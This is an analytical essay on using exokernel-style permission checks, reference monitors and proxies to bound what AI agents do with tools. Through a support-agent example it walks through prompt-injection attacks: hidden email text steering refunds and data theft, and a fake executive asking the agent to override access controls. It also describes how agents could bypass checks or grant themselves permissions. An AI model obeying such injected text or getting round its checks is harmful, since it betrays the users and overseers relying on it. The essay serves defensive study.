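# Can a permission-checking layer bound what an AI agent does with its tools?

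## Exokernels, AI agents and the question

An exokernel is an operating-system kernel that protects a computer's resources and shares them out among programs, but leaves every other decision about those resources to the programs. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the first one in the mid-1990s, mainly to make software faster. The design is now also relevant to AI agents, programs in which a language model reads mail, edits files and spends money by calling on other software. Companies and private users run these agents, but nobody can predict everything they will do. Kernel designers have faced a similar problem for decades, since they can't predict what an application will do either.

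Applying the exokernel's division of labour to agents gives a minimal form of control. Ordinary, non-learned software outside the agent allows or refuses each of the agent's requests by checking who owns the resource and who has permission to use it. This software, called the enforcement layer or "the layer", does not judge whether a request is wise. How much it can secure depends a good deal on what "protection" meant in the original exokernel design.

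### Protection and management

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Every other program must go through it to reach the disk, memory or network, using fixed requests called system calls. *The Exokernel Operating System Architecture* (Engler, 1998), an MIT doctoral thesis, divides the work of a traditional operating system into abstraction and protection. The system abstracts the hardware by turning disk blocks into files and processor time into running programs. It also protects applications from each other. Because they can reach resources only through the operating system, it can stop a buggy or malicious one from wrecking the rest.

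The MIT group objected to the way traditional systems combine these two jobs. In *Exokernel*, the 1995 paper that introduced the design, Engler, Kaashoek and O'Toole argued that no single way of abstracting a resource suits every program. A database, for instance, sometimes accesses its data in a very predictable pattern. The kernel has no information about that pattern, so it applies its general rule of evicting from memory whatever has gone unused the longest, and the database slows down. The paper cites a measurement in which applications that controlled their own file caching ran in up to 45% less time.

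The remedy was to remove management from the kernel and leave only protection. An exokernel should protect a disk without a built-in definition of a file, and protect the memory behind a screen without a built-in definition of a window. For this it mostly needs tables of who owns what.

To protect resources in this sense, an exokernel tracks who owns each one, guards every point at which a program uses a resource or attaches itself to one, and revokes access. For example, when a program requests a page of physical memory (a small fixed-size block), the exokernel records the owner and the capabilities for reading and writing that page. A capability is an unforgeable token that both names a resource and carries permission to use it. The kernel then refuses any request to access the page that doesn't come with a sufficient capability. When memory runs short, the kernel requests a page back and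 lets the program choose which one to give up. If the program doesn't comply, the kernel takes a page by force. A technique called secure binding keeps all this fast by doing the slow part of the check once, when the program attaches itself to the resource.

Library operating systems manage the resources. They are unprivileged code that programmers link into applications, and they build files, processes, network connections and so on from the raw resources the exokernel provides. In an example from Engler's thesis, an unmodified UNIX program that uses a standard library called ExOS shares a machine and its disk with a specialised program that has its own network and file code. The kernel trusts neither library and doesn't need to, because a library that misbehaves damages only the application that uses it.

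Engler defined protection narrowly. An exokernel keeps a program away from resources that belong to others, but leaves the program to manage its own. Suppose two programs share a buffer, with a counter that records how many bytes are in it. Engler did not regard the counter's accuracy, though desirable, as a protection matter, because a program with permission to write to the buffer can fill it with garbage anyway, and an accurate count would not make anyone safer.

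Other designs of the period also shrank or divided the kernel. A microkernel moves code out of the kernel into separate servers, but those servers are still privileged and applications still can't change them. A virtual machine monitor gives each operating system its own emulated computer, isolated from the others. The exokernel lets programs that don't trust each other work on the same disk and memory, with a check at each point of contact. An office agent would be of little use in an isolated copy of the office's systems, so the exokernel is the closer model for it.

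The project aimed to give applications speed and freedom. On Aegis, the 1995 prototype, most basic kernel operations ran 10 to 100 times faster than on Ultrix, a mature commercial UNIX. *Application Performance and Flexibility on Exokernel Systems* (Kaashoek, Engler and colleagues, 1997) described a web server that used its control over disk and network to run up to eight times faster than the best UNIX server measured on the same hardware. Some ordinary UNIX programs ran up to four times faster without changes. By the time of his thesis, Engler cared at least as much about innovation. There are far more application programmers than kernel programmers, and if operating-system code is in a library, any of them can try a new idea without endangering other people's programs. The design had to contain hostile software, but this was a requirement rather than the goal. The MIT group wanted to give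 untrusted code as much power as they safely could, which is nearly the opposite of using their design to restrain an agent.

### What an agent is

The word "agent" has had many meanings. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, had collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter before he settled on a short one, that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An LLM, or large language model, is a learned program that continues text. The tools let it do things beyond writing, such as searching the web or sending mail. The goal, which may come from a person or another model, gives the loop a stopping point. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in their study of agent security, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, and it is precise enough for most purposes.

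The model itself never touches a file or a mail server. The software loop around it, which programmers call the harness, does that work. Willison, in *How coding agents work*, gives the example of a weather lookup. The harness starts the conversation by telling the model that it can get the weather by writing a certain expression with a city's name in it. When a user asks about San Francisco, the model writes the expression. The harness finds it in the text, runs the real weather function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, because the model keeps nothing in memory between steps. A tool call is a structured request like this one, which the agent makes and ordinary software carries out. Pirch and colleagues describe a fuller version, in which the harness waits for an event, such as an incoming message or a timer, and then builds a prompt from stored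 memory and descriptions of the available tools. The loop then alternates between model output and tool results until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches its maximum number of steps. Because the harness always receives a request as text before executing it, a check can be placed between those two steps.

The loop also exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which text the agent reads causes it to follow instructions its user or owner did not give. The user's request, the contents of a file and the output of a tool all reach the model as one stream of text, and the model cannot tell them apart (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Ring-0 by Default*). A web page or an email can therefore contain a sentence addressed to any agent that reads it. In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company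 Barracuda had found real phishing messages written to fool the human reader that also carry hidden instructions for an AI assistant working through the same inbox.

### The agent in the application's place

In the exokernel analogy, the permission-checking layer corresponds to the kernel and the agent to the application. Tool calls correspond to system calls, and mailboxes, folders and payment services to memory pages and disk blocks. The agent's side includes everything the model produces as it works, including its plans, its notes to itself, and the scripts it writes and runs. Like a library operating system, these organise how the agent uses its resources, and the layer trusts them no more than an exokernel trusts a library. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) explicitly adopts the library operating system for agents that write their own tools. Its governing principle is that an agent can make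 new requests with a tool it builds, but the tool doesn't give it new permissions.

Earlier "LLM as operating system" proposals from 2023, including AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "LLM OS", used the learned model as the kernel instead.

In more recent work, researchers mostly agree that the protection has to sit outside the model, but they describe the system differently. Pirch and colleagues cast the model as an untrusted user and the software that runs it as the kernel. Li and colleagues treat the whole agent as an operating system, with the model as its processor. They searched current agents for 116 mechanisms from standard operating-systems textbooks. Eleven had carried over intact and 65 were missing, most of them protections. They also found that, by default, whatever the model outputs runs with every permission of the person whose computer it is on. Builders would therefore have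 to add a permission-checking layer to most agents.

Several current systems also do more than a layer modeled on an exokernel, which checks only ownership and permissions. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a kernel outside the model that every interaction must pass through, but this kernel is also meant to catch untrusted content and poisoned memory before they reach the model's reasoning. Zhang's runtime attaches labels to data and can require a human's approval.

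The analogy is loose in at least two ways. An exokernel protects resources as close to the hardware as possible, where permission to write means permission to change some bytes, whereas an email or a refund affects people. The exokernel's designers also worried about one program damaging another, but an agent can also harm the person it works for, using that person's own mail and money.

The kernel's distrust of the application does carry over. A kernel's protection is supposed to hold whatever the application does, and Pirch and colleagues demand the same for agents: protection should survive even when an attacker fully controls the model's output. Models have become much better at resisting injection, which can make this demand look too pessimistic. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129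 browser test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks made through chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). It did worse against attacks that came through tools and outside content, as an attack on a mailbox would.

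These gains are real, but the success rates cover only attacks that somebody thought to try. Willison (2026), writing about some 6,000 failed attempts to break one AI assistant, accepted that the training works but still advised against deploying an agent anywhere a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. That advice seems right, particularly for email, where an attacker can easily keep trying after many failures. An agent can also cause harm without an injection, by misreading an honest request or making a mistake. If the layer's guarantee holds even when the agent does the worst thing available to it, it holds in all these cases, and nobody has to estimate how likely each one is.

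### Rosa's agent

Rosa handles support at an online shop, and an agent does the routine part of her job. The agent may do four things:

- read her mailbox;
- send mail from her address;
- read and write files in the folder /support;
- call the refund service for orders in her region.

Each of these is a permission, meaning a recorded right of a principal to perform one kind of operation on one resource. A principal is any person, organisation or program that can own resources and hold permissions, so Rosa, the shop and the agent are all principals. The list is complete, so the agent may read Rosa's mail but not delete it. It has no access to a colleague's mailbox or to the payroll files, and it can't refund an order from another region.

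A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked. The agent reads the message, opens the returns policy in /support, calls the refund service for the order, adds a line to a log in the same folder, and sends the customer an apology. For each of these five tool calls, the layer finds a matching permission and allows the call.

The next message in the inbox looks like another complaint, but it also contains a paragraph in white type on a white background, addressed to any software that reads it. Suppose this hidden text takes full control of the agent, which now works for a stranger who wants money and customer data and is in no hurry. The agent can plan, write code, and try any sequence of tool calls. The layer can't detect the change and keeps looking up permissions as it did for the kettle. If the agent might try anything, what does a check of ownership and permissions still rule out?

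## What the layer checks and what that guarantees

A check of ownership and permissions blocks every tool call that needs a permission the agent lacks. Let G be the set of permissions the agent holds, called grants, each written as a (resource, operation) pair such as (/support, write). Let need(c) be the set of pairs that a tool call c requires. The layer runs c only if the grants in G cover every pair in need(c). A grant covers a pair if it names the same operation on the same resource or on a larger resource that contains it, so (/support, write) covers writing to every file in the /support folder.

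A call can need several pairs. If Rosa's agent mails a customer the returns policy as an attachment, the call needs permission to read that file and permission to send from Rosa's address, and the layer refuses it if either is missing. Nothing else affects the decision, including the wording of the mail, earlier calls and the agent's reasons for sending it.

### The access matrix and secure bindings

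Computer scientists have written grants down in roughly this form since the early 1970s. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, arranged them in a table, the access matrix. Each row stands for a domain, his word for anything that can have permissions of its own, such as a user or a running program. Each column stands for an object that needs protection, and each cell lists what that domain may do to that object. If Rosa's region is the north, part of the matrix for her shop might look like this:

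| | Rosa's mail account | /support | Northern orders | Payroll files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | read, send, delete | read, write | refund | |
| Rosa's agent | read, send | read, write | refund | |
| Payroll clerk | | read | | read, write |

G is the agent's row. Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems rarely store the whole matrix. A system can instead store each row with its domain, as a list of capabilities, or each column with its object, as an access control list. The layer can use either.

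Lampson also gave rules for changing the table. A domain that owns an object can add any entry to the object's column. A domain that holds a permission but doesn't own the object can pass the permission on only if the permission carries a mark called the copy flag. Lampson pointed out that without this restriction, nobody could stop a subordinate program that still has bugs from giving access away. An agent is such a program, so Rosa should leave the copy flag off every permission she grants it and not make it the owner of any object.

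In Lampson's model, object names are arbitrary numbers with no meaning to the protection system, and the only permission it interprets is "owner". When a program asks to read a file, the file-handling software looks for the string "read" in the table cell for that program and file, and refuses the request if it isn't there. The same table can therefore protect refunds as easily as files.

Working out which cell a request concerns can be hard, even though looking up the cell is easy. A network packet, for example, reaches an exokernel as a string of bytes, and a kernel with no built-in definition of a connection can't determine which program should receive it. Engler solved this with a secure binding, which he wrote lets a kernel "protect resources without understanding them". Each program gives the kernel a packet filter, a small piece of code that recognises the program's own packets. The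 kernel checks once that the filter won't take packets meant for another program, then runs it on every packet that arrives.

A permission-checking layer for agents has the same difficulty with refunds and calendars. Someone who understands refunds has to write code that turns a refund request into a resource and an operation.

### From a tool call to a yes or no

Sharma and Grossman (2026) built such a layer, called AC4A (Access Control for Agents). It is modeled on Unix file permissions rather than exokernels, but it too leaves the meaning of each resource to the application. The application, such as a calendar or travel site, supplies a tree of resource types, a list of operations and two functions. AC4A records the grants and runs the check.

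The tree puts larger resources above the smaller ones they contain. In a calendar, Year is above Month, which is above Day, and a permission for a year covers all its months. A path with its values filled in, such as Year(2026)::Month(June), identifies a particular resource, and a question mark stands for every possible value. AC4A treats the values as opaque strings. An application could harmlessly define a month named "Marchuary", because a permission for it has no use unless some call requires it.

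The first of the two functions, the permission function, computes need(c). It takes the call's name and actual arguments and returns permissions that suffice for the call. For a call that reads events from 1 January to 15 February, it may return permission for exactly those 46 days or round up to the two whole months. Rounding up is safe, but it makes the layer refuse an agent that has permission for only the 46 days.

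The second function, resource_difference, takes one needed resource and one granted resource and returns whatever part of the need the grant leaves uncovered. The checking algorithm uses it to subtract grants from the need:

1. Take one of the operations the call requires, and collect the agent's grants for that operation.
2. Set the remainder to everything the call needs under that operation.
3. Go through the grants. For each one, replace every item in the remainder with what resource_difference returns for that item and that grant.
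4. If the grants run out while something is left in the remainder, refuse the call.
5. If the remainder becomes empty, move to the next operation. Allow the call when no operations are left.

Suppose the shop's refund service has a tree with Region above Order, and Rosa's agent holds Region(North)::Order(?) for the operation "refund". The agent asks for a refund on order 4417 for the cracked kettle. The permission function looks up the order, finds that it is in the North region and returns Region(North)::Order(4417) with the operation "refund". The agent's grant covers every northern order, so resource_difference returns the empty set and the call runs.

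The agent then follows the hidden text in the next message and asks for a refund on order 9020, which belongs to a southern customer. This time the need is Region(South)::Order(9020). The northern grant covers none of it, so resource_difference returns the whole need. There are no other refund grants to try, so the layer refuses the call and sends the agent an error message. Repeating the request gives the same result.

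The example works only if the permission function reads the region from the shop's own order records. If it took the region from an argument the agent fills in, a hijacked agent would write "North" and get the money.

The other function, resource_difference, can fail too. The algorithm is sound only if resource_difference never drops a part of the need that the grant leaves uncovered. Sharma and Grossman write that it is enough for the function never to return anything outside the original need. That condition is too weak, because a function that always returned the empty set would meet it, and the algorithm would then allow every call. Returning too much is less harmful, since it only causes unnecessary refusals.

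Sharma and Grossman tried AC4A on a flight booking that involved Outlook's calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read the calendar for June could not read July or add an event in June, and it could not see the credit card until the user allowed it. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests by hand. The demonstration shows the mechanism working on real applications, but it doesn't measure how well it resists someone trying to bypass it.

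### A longer check in Agent libOS

Zhang, who cites the original exokernel paper, requires more before an operation runs in Agent libOS. Six conditions must all hold:

- the process making the request is live;
- it holds a capability for this operation on this resource;
- the operation falls under a ceiling set for the current task, where there is one;
- a fixed policy or a human approves it;
- the budget has room for it;
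- it runs through one of the runtime's own basic operations, which identifies the exact resource.

The capability and the ceiling together serve as G. An operation runs only if both permit it, and human approval can't make up for a missing capability. Because every condition must hold, adding another can't enlarge the set of operations that run.

The same structure enforces the rule that new tools bring no new permissions. When an agent writes a tool, the runtime executes it in a separate process that can act outside itself only through a system call, which leads to the same basic operations and checks as any built-in tool. If Rosa's agent wrote a tool named refund_anyone, every southern refund would still fail. A child agent gets permissions no wider than its parent's, and restoring an agent from a saved state doesn't bring back permissions revoked since the save. The rule applies only to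 resources that already exist, so the runtime may give an agent a capability for an object it creates.

Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks, each with a list of allowed and forbidden effects. Some scripts tried to gain access by registering tools, starting child agents or reusing saved states. Zhang also ran the tasks on versions of the runtime with one part removed, and on three deliberately simple alternatives.

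| Version | Unauthorised effects, out of those performed | Refusals, out of allowed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full runtime | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
| Without approval at the basic operations | 0 of 118 | 0 of 118 |
| Without isolation between namespaces | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 |
| Without narrowing of child agents' permissions | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |
| Direct tool wrapper | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Wrapper that asks for confirmation | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
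| Tools allowed or barred by category | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |

The second column of figures is needed because a layer could score perfectly on the first by refusing everything. Removing the isolation or the narrowing let forbidden effects through, so the tests can detect at least some defects. Removing approval did not change the number of unauthorised effects. Either the other conditions were already enough, or the suite has no task in which only approval would prevent an unauthorised effect.

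These tests used scripted actions rather than actions chosen by a model. Scripting helps in examining the runtime, because a well-behaved model might never have attempted anything forbidden. But the scripts contain only the attacks Zhang thought of. The 119 effects aren't a random sample of what the runtime will do, and an attacker who finds one gap will use it every time. Even if they were a random sample, zero failures would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a true failure rate of about 2.5%. Zhang therefore declines to estimate real-world risk from the figures. In a separate trial with a real model, all 12 runs passed their safety checks, but the trial covered only one model and a small set of tasks.

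### The guarantee and its proof

Only a proof can cover every possible sequence of calls. The trace c₁, c₂, …, cₙ is the sequence of tool calls carried out in one run. The permitted set P is the set of calls c for which G covers need(c). The layer guarantees that every call in the trace belongs to P, whatever the agent does.

The proof is by induction on the length of the trace. An empty trace contains no calls, so it contains no forbidden ones. Suppose the first k calls all belong to P, and consider the next call that runs. It must have gone through the layer, which runs a call only if G covers what the call needs, so it also belongs to P. The statement therefore holds for k + 1 calls and, by induction, for traces of every length. If someone authorized to change the grants does so during the run, the same argument works with the grants in force at each step.

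A check this simple barely needs the induction, since the layer decides each call separately. Induction becomes necessary when a decision depends on earlier calls. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, proved a guarantee of that kind for agents that test websites for weaknesses. In their example, a client allows requests only to its own subdomains, limits the agent to 10,000 requests and wants the reports sent to a single dashboard. A monitor compares each proposed action with these terms and with everything the agent has done so far. A page on the tested site contains hidden text that tells the agent to send its findings elsewhere. The monitor blocks the request because the address is out of scope, regardless of why the agent made it.

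Neither proof depends on how the agent picks its next call, so both hold whether the agent is a careful model, a confused one or a random-number generator. David and colleagues list the cases their proof covers, including agents controlled by injected text, agents with a backdoor, and agents that fake good behaviour. The proof still holds if the agent is trained further, because it covers every call the agent could propose. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) contains another induction of the same form, for any trace that an adversarial model generates.

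For Rosa, this means the agent will never use a tool call to open the payroll files, delete her mail or refund a southern order, however many messages the stranger sends. Tests of a model's resistance to prompt injection can't support such a guarantee.

### What the proof assumes

The guarantee depends on three premises about the software and people around the agent. The first is complete mediation, which requires every access to a protected resource to pass through the check. The proof used this premise to establish that a call could reach execution only through the layer, but real agent systems don't always satisfy it.

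The second premise is that the layer computes need(c) correctly. Overestimating the need causes some needless refusals, while underestimating it lets the agent do things nobody permitted. AC4A cannot independently verify what a permission function returns, and its designers consider writing and maintaining these functions its most significant practical limitation. Their sample function for a calendar shows how easy it is to make a mistake. It picks the operation by searching the call's name for words such as "create" or "update", and defaults to "read" if it finds none. A call named delete_event would therefore need only permission to read.

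Free-form commands make this much harder. One command can start a script that opens files and contacts other machines, and the text of the command may not show that it does so. Zhang ran into this problem with Git, a program for tracking versions of code, whose options and settings can cause other programs to run. Agent libOS therefore gives agents a fixed set of Git operations instead of the raw command line.

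*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the raw commands. It first runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system and holds its network requests at a gate. It records what the command does, then either makes the changes real or discards them. Where the record leaves doubt about how data moved, Tether assumes the worse case. On two sets of coding tasks, it stopped every attack whose actions it could fully trace, but wrongly flagged 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. So need(c) can be estimated from above even for arbitrary commands, though some harmless work is lost.

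The third premise is that only trusted parties change G. If an agent can edit its own row of the matrix, it can permit itself any call, and the theorem still holds but no longer limits what the agent does. AC4A normally leaves grants to the user, but the prototype also has a mode named YOLO, in which a language model identifies any permission the agent is missing and activates it without asking the user. Sharma and Grossman say this mode offers no security beyond a log of what happened. Even when only people can change G, they can still grant permissions they shouldn't, and the proof does not rule that out.

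All three premises depend on the trusted computing base, which is all the software, hardware and people whose failure could break the guarantee. Zhang's includes the Python interpreter, the database, the host operating system and the person who approves requests. Machine-checked proofs don't remove this dependence. David and colleagues verified their core theorems in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but they note that Lean confirms only that the theorems follow from the premises, not that any real installation meets them.

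### What a monitor can enforce

A guarantee that nothing forbidden happens is easier to provide than a guarantee that something useful does. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limit for any mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor sees a single run, and only the part of it that has already happened. A rule it can enforce must therefore have three features:

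- it judges each run separately, without comparing it to other runs that might have occurred;
- once a run has broken the rule, nothing later can repair the breach, because the run might end right there;
- every breach happens at some definite step.

Rules with these features are safety properties. In symbols, let Γ be the set of acceptable runs, let σ[..i] be the first i steps of a run σ, and let τ be any continuation. Then Γ is a safety property if

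σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ.

A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a point after which no continuation could make the run acceptable. Schneider proved that no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly a given rule unless that rule is a safety property.

Access control qualifies because a breach occurs at the moment a program attempts an operation it has no permission for. The rule "The customer eventually gets her refund" doesn't qualify. However long the agent has waited, it could still issue the refund at the next step, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a payment. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver it. Similarly, the layer could limit Rosa's agent to a single call, the kettle refund, and the agent could still do nothing.

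Adding a deadline turns the refund rule into a safety property, because a breach now occurs at a definite time. The layer still can't enforce the rule, because refusing calls doesn't keep the deadline from passing. Schneider used a similar example to show that monitors can't enforce every safety property. Basin et al. (2012) later refined his analysis by separating the events a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe.

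David and colleagues mention more powerful monitors, which edit a program's actions and can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. For Rosa, such a monitor might issue the late refund itself. But then it would have to decide which customers deserve refunds, and in exokernel terms it would be managing the resource as well as protecting it.

A layer that checks only permissions also enforces far fewer rules than Schneider's limit allows. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this by recording whether the program has read a file, but a permission check keeps no record of earlier calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts rules for agents by what a monitor must examine: the current call alone, earlier events, the time since those events, or the meaning of free text. The layer can enforce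 only the first kind.

### Calls and outcomes

Everything proved so far concerns calls, but whether Rosa's shop comes to harm also depends on what those calls set off in the world. The layer keeps the trace inside P*, the set of all sequences of permitted calls. This guarantees an acceptable outcome only if every sequence in P* leads to one, and for Rosa's agent some clearly do not. Using only permitted calls, the hijacked agent could in one afternoon refund every order in the north, mail the contents of her inbox to a stranger and fill the returns policy with nonsense.

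The harm can also be much smaller and involve no attacker. Sharma and Grossman describe an agent that is given write access to a date so that it can change one appointment, and later uses the same permission to delete another appointment on that day. They say that access control can't ensure that an agent performs the correct action. David and colleagues' theorem has a similar limit. It doesn't cover attacks in the content of a request that the contract allows, and for those they offer only checks that an attacker might get past. Sistla and colleagues go further, arguing that when an attack breaks no system-level rule and is harmful only because of its meaning, no formal guardrail can prevent it without making the agent less useful.

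A bound on calls still bounds outcomes, which can be no worse than the worst result that any sequence in P* can produce. If the north has $80,000 in refundable orders, and the refund service won't refund the same order twice, the agent can refund at most $80,000. Rosa can calculate this limit without knowing anything about the model. She may find it far too high, but a narrower grant would lower it.

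The calculation also leaves out outcomes that depend on people acting on what the agent sends them. The layer guarantees that no call by the agent will change the payroll files, but the payroll clerk can change them, and the agent has permission to write to the clerk from Rosa's address.

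## Whether every effect passes through the layer

The proof depends on the assumption that a call can take effect only after the layer has checked it. If Rosa's agent can also run a script that contacts the refund service directly, that assumption is false, and the agent could refund a southern order without any check. Whether the assumption holds depends on where the check is placed and how well the checking software withstands an attack.

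### The reference monitor

The US Air Force ran into this problem around 1970, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It asked a panel of experts how to protect secret files if one of the users is malicious and can write any program he likes. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the panel's answer, the reference monitor. Under this design, the system compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user has permission to do. The list is an access matrix like Lampson's, and the mechanism that does the comparing must meet three requirements:

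- nobody can tamper with it;
- the system always invokes it;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

"Always invoked" is the premise of complete mediation. The other two requirements support it, because an agent could switch off a check it can tamper with, and a check too large to examine may have an undiscovered gap. Anderson added that any programs that a system exempts from the check become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standards.

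Commercial systems of the time fell well short. Anderson's example was a Honeywell machine whose hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with this restriction switched off. Counting the operating system as part of the check didn't help, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to analyse completely, and test teams had already broken into it. Anderson wrote that when such a team finds nothing, the security of the system is unknown.

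### Three places for the check

A designer can put the check in the agent's own software loop, in the operating system or network around the agent, or at the service that owns the resource. Suppose somebody gave Rosa's agent three more general ways to act. It can run a script with a shell command, which is a line of text telling the operating system what to do. It can click a button in a browser. It can also send the refund service an API call, a request in a format meant for programs. The information available to the check depends on where it sits:

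| | In the agent's loop | In the operating system or network | At the refund service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command that runs a script | The text of the command | Files opened, programs started, addresses contacted | Any refund request the script sends |
| Click on "Refund" in a browser | A button, or a position on the screen | Encrypted traffic to the shop's site | The order, and the login that asked |
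| API call | The call's name and arguments | Encrypted traffic to the refund service | The order, and the login that asked |

A check in the loop works well for API calls but badly for shell commands, which may contain only the name of a script. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes an agent system in which nearly everything goes through the shell. The system runs each agent as an ordinary process (a running program) on a Unix-like operating system and gives it four tools. Three of them start, replace or end a process, and the fourth runs shell commands. The agent uses the fourth both to edit files and to compile programs, so a check on tool names would be almost useless.

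Quine relies on the operating system's kernel for isolation instead. The memory hardware keeps agents out of each other's memory, and an administrator can limit or kill an agent like any other process. But agents share the file system by default, and an agent that Rosa starts from her own account normally runs with all her permissions. The kernel would check every access against Rosa's row of the matrix, not the agent's.

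With the right row, an operating-system check covers a script's use of local files however the script is written. Tether, which tries out commands on a disposable copy of the file system, works at this level. Remote services are harder to check because a refund request leaves the computer as encrypted traffic, so a northern refund looks the same as a southern one. Unless something on the way decrypts the traffic, the operating system or network can only allow or block the refund service as a whole.

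The refund service has the order, the region and the operation for each request. Every refund goes through it, so a check there covers scripts, clicks and API calls. This is the best place to check refunds, but every other service would need its own check. The agent also needs its own login so that the service can distinguish it from Rosa. If the agent clicks through a browser in which Rosa is logged in, the service treats the request as hers and applies her permissions.

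Most shops can't rewrite the services they use, so it is more practical to combine network restrictions with control of credentials. The operating system and network block every outgoing connection from the agent's computer except the one to the layer. The layer holds the passwords and keys for the services, and the agent never gets them. If a script tries to contact the refund service directly, the connection is blocked, and even if it got through, the script would have no key. This arrangement gives complete mediation for remote services, and the layer still receives structured requests that it can interpret.

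The layer also needs its own list of tools. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to discover and call tools on other computers. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) lists several checks that the protocol leaves out. An agent's software learns which tools exist from the server that offers them, and it typically shows all of them to the model. Accepting a server in effect means accepting every tool it offers, including tools added later. The usual security certificates confirm that the software has reached the server it asked for, but not that anyone approved that server as a source of tools.

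### Prompts compared with a proxy

Some builders put the restriction in the prompt and rely on the model to obey it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in which the rate of unauthorised calls was between 48.5% and 68.5% under prompt-only control, and 0% when a proxy, a program placed between the agent and its tools, filtered the tools.

The figures come from Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, but the higher ones describe something else. They come from models that had received no instructions about which tools were forbidden. The mistake is understandable, because the abstract of Uppala's paper also attaches this range to models told not to use the tools. With a written list of allowed tools in the prompt, the rates were lower:

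| Model | No instructions | Allowed tools listed in the prompt | Tools filtered by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Uppala built a registry of 507 tools modeled on real services and labeled each with a domain such as payments or analytics. He wrote 200 tasks in which the most suitable tool lay outside the agent's own domain. Some tasks named the forbidden operation, and others only implied it, claimed special permission, or led up to it with a harmless first request. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer asks an analytics agent to override the access controls for an urgent $5,000 refund. Without instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the refund tool.

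The proxy checks permissions twice. When the agent requests the list of tools, the proxy returns only those in the agent's permitted domains. When the agent makes a call, the proxy checks the domain again, in case the model calls a tool it was never shown. The first check added about 1.5 milliseconds to a typical tool listing in Uppala's local test.

The 0% holds by construction, as Uppala says, and would hold for any model, so it is not really an experimental result. The study did measure how badly prompts do, but its setup was rather harsh because it forced the models to call some tool every time, so a model that recognised a forbidden request could not decline. In a separate test, Uppala let the models choose whether to call a tool, and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With only the prompt to restrain them, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of cases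 and Llama 3.1 8B in 13%. All three models are far weaker than the best of late 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to what a current model would do.

The study supports moving the check out of the model, mainly because nobody could have predicted which model would obey instructions. Llama had one of the highest rates without instructions and the lowest with them. But the proxy's rate of zero covers only calls that go through it. Uppala excludes stolen signing keys, a corrupted tool registry, and agents that hand work to another agent with wider permissions. An agent with a shell and a payment key could also bypass the proxy.

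Lee and Lee also ran a comparison, with the check on the data owner's side. They work on systems through which companies exchange trade documents under contracts that may require, for example, anonymising a field before release. When the prompt stated this duty, the protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases, which is unsurprising because a model can't obey an instruction about data until it has received the data. When ordinary software applied the duty to the tool call and its result, the fields reached the model in 0 of 105 cases. But the software acted only on the fields that the contract named, and values outside those fields got through in all seven further cases.

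### What verification has achieved

Placing the check correctly meets only one of Anderson's requirements. Someone must also show that the agent can't tamper with the check and that the check's code is correct. The seL4 microkernel's developers went as far as using a computer to check mathematical proofs about its code, so their confidence doesn't depend on failed attempts to break in.

*seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proves two limits on what programs running on the seL4 kernel can do. Both depend on a policy that records which parts of the system may change which others. The first limit, integrity, is that no program can use the kernel to change anything the policy doesn't allow it to change. The second, "authority confinement", is that programs can pass access rights to each other, but the policy limits how far those rights spread, however it happens (Brecknell,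 2022, *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems*). "Authority" here means rights that the kernel records, and doesn't include what a program could achieve by persuading someone, such as a payroll clerk.

The proof has two stages. The first shows that an abstract specification of the kernel respects the limits, and the second shows that the C code does nothing the specification rules out. The limits therefore hold for the code that runs, and an attacker can't escape them through a programming error in the verified part.

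Integrity covers writing but not reading. In 2013 Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, added a proof of information-flow enforcement for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. The theorem applies to a system divided into partitions, with a policy that sets which partitions may send information to which others. Activity in one partition can then affect what another observes only along the permitted routes.

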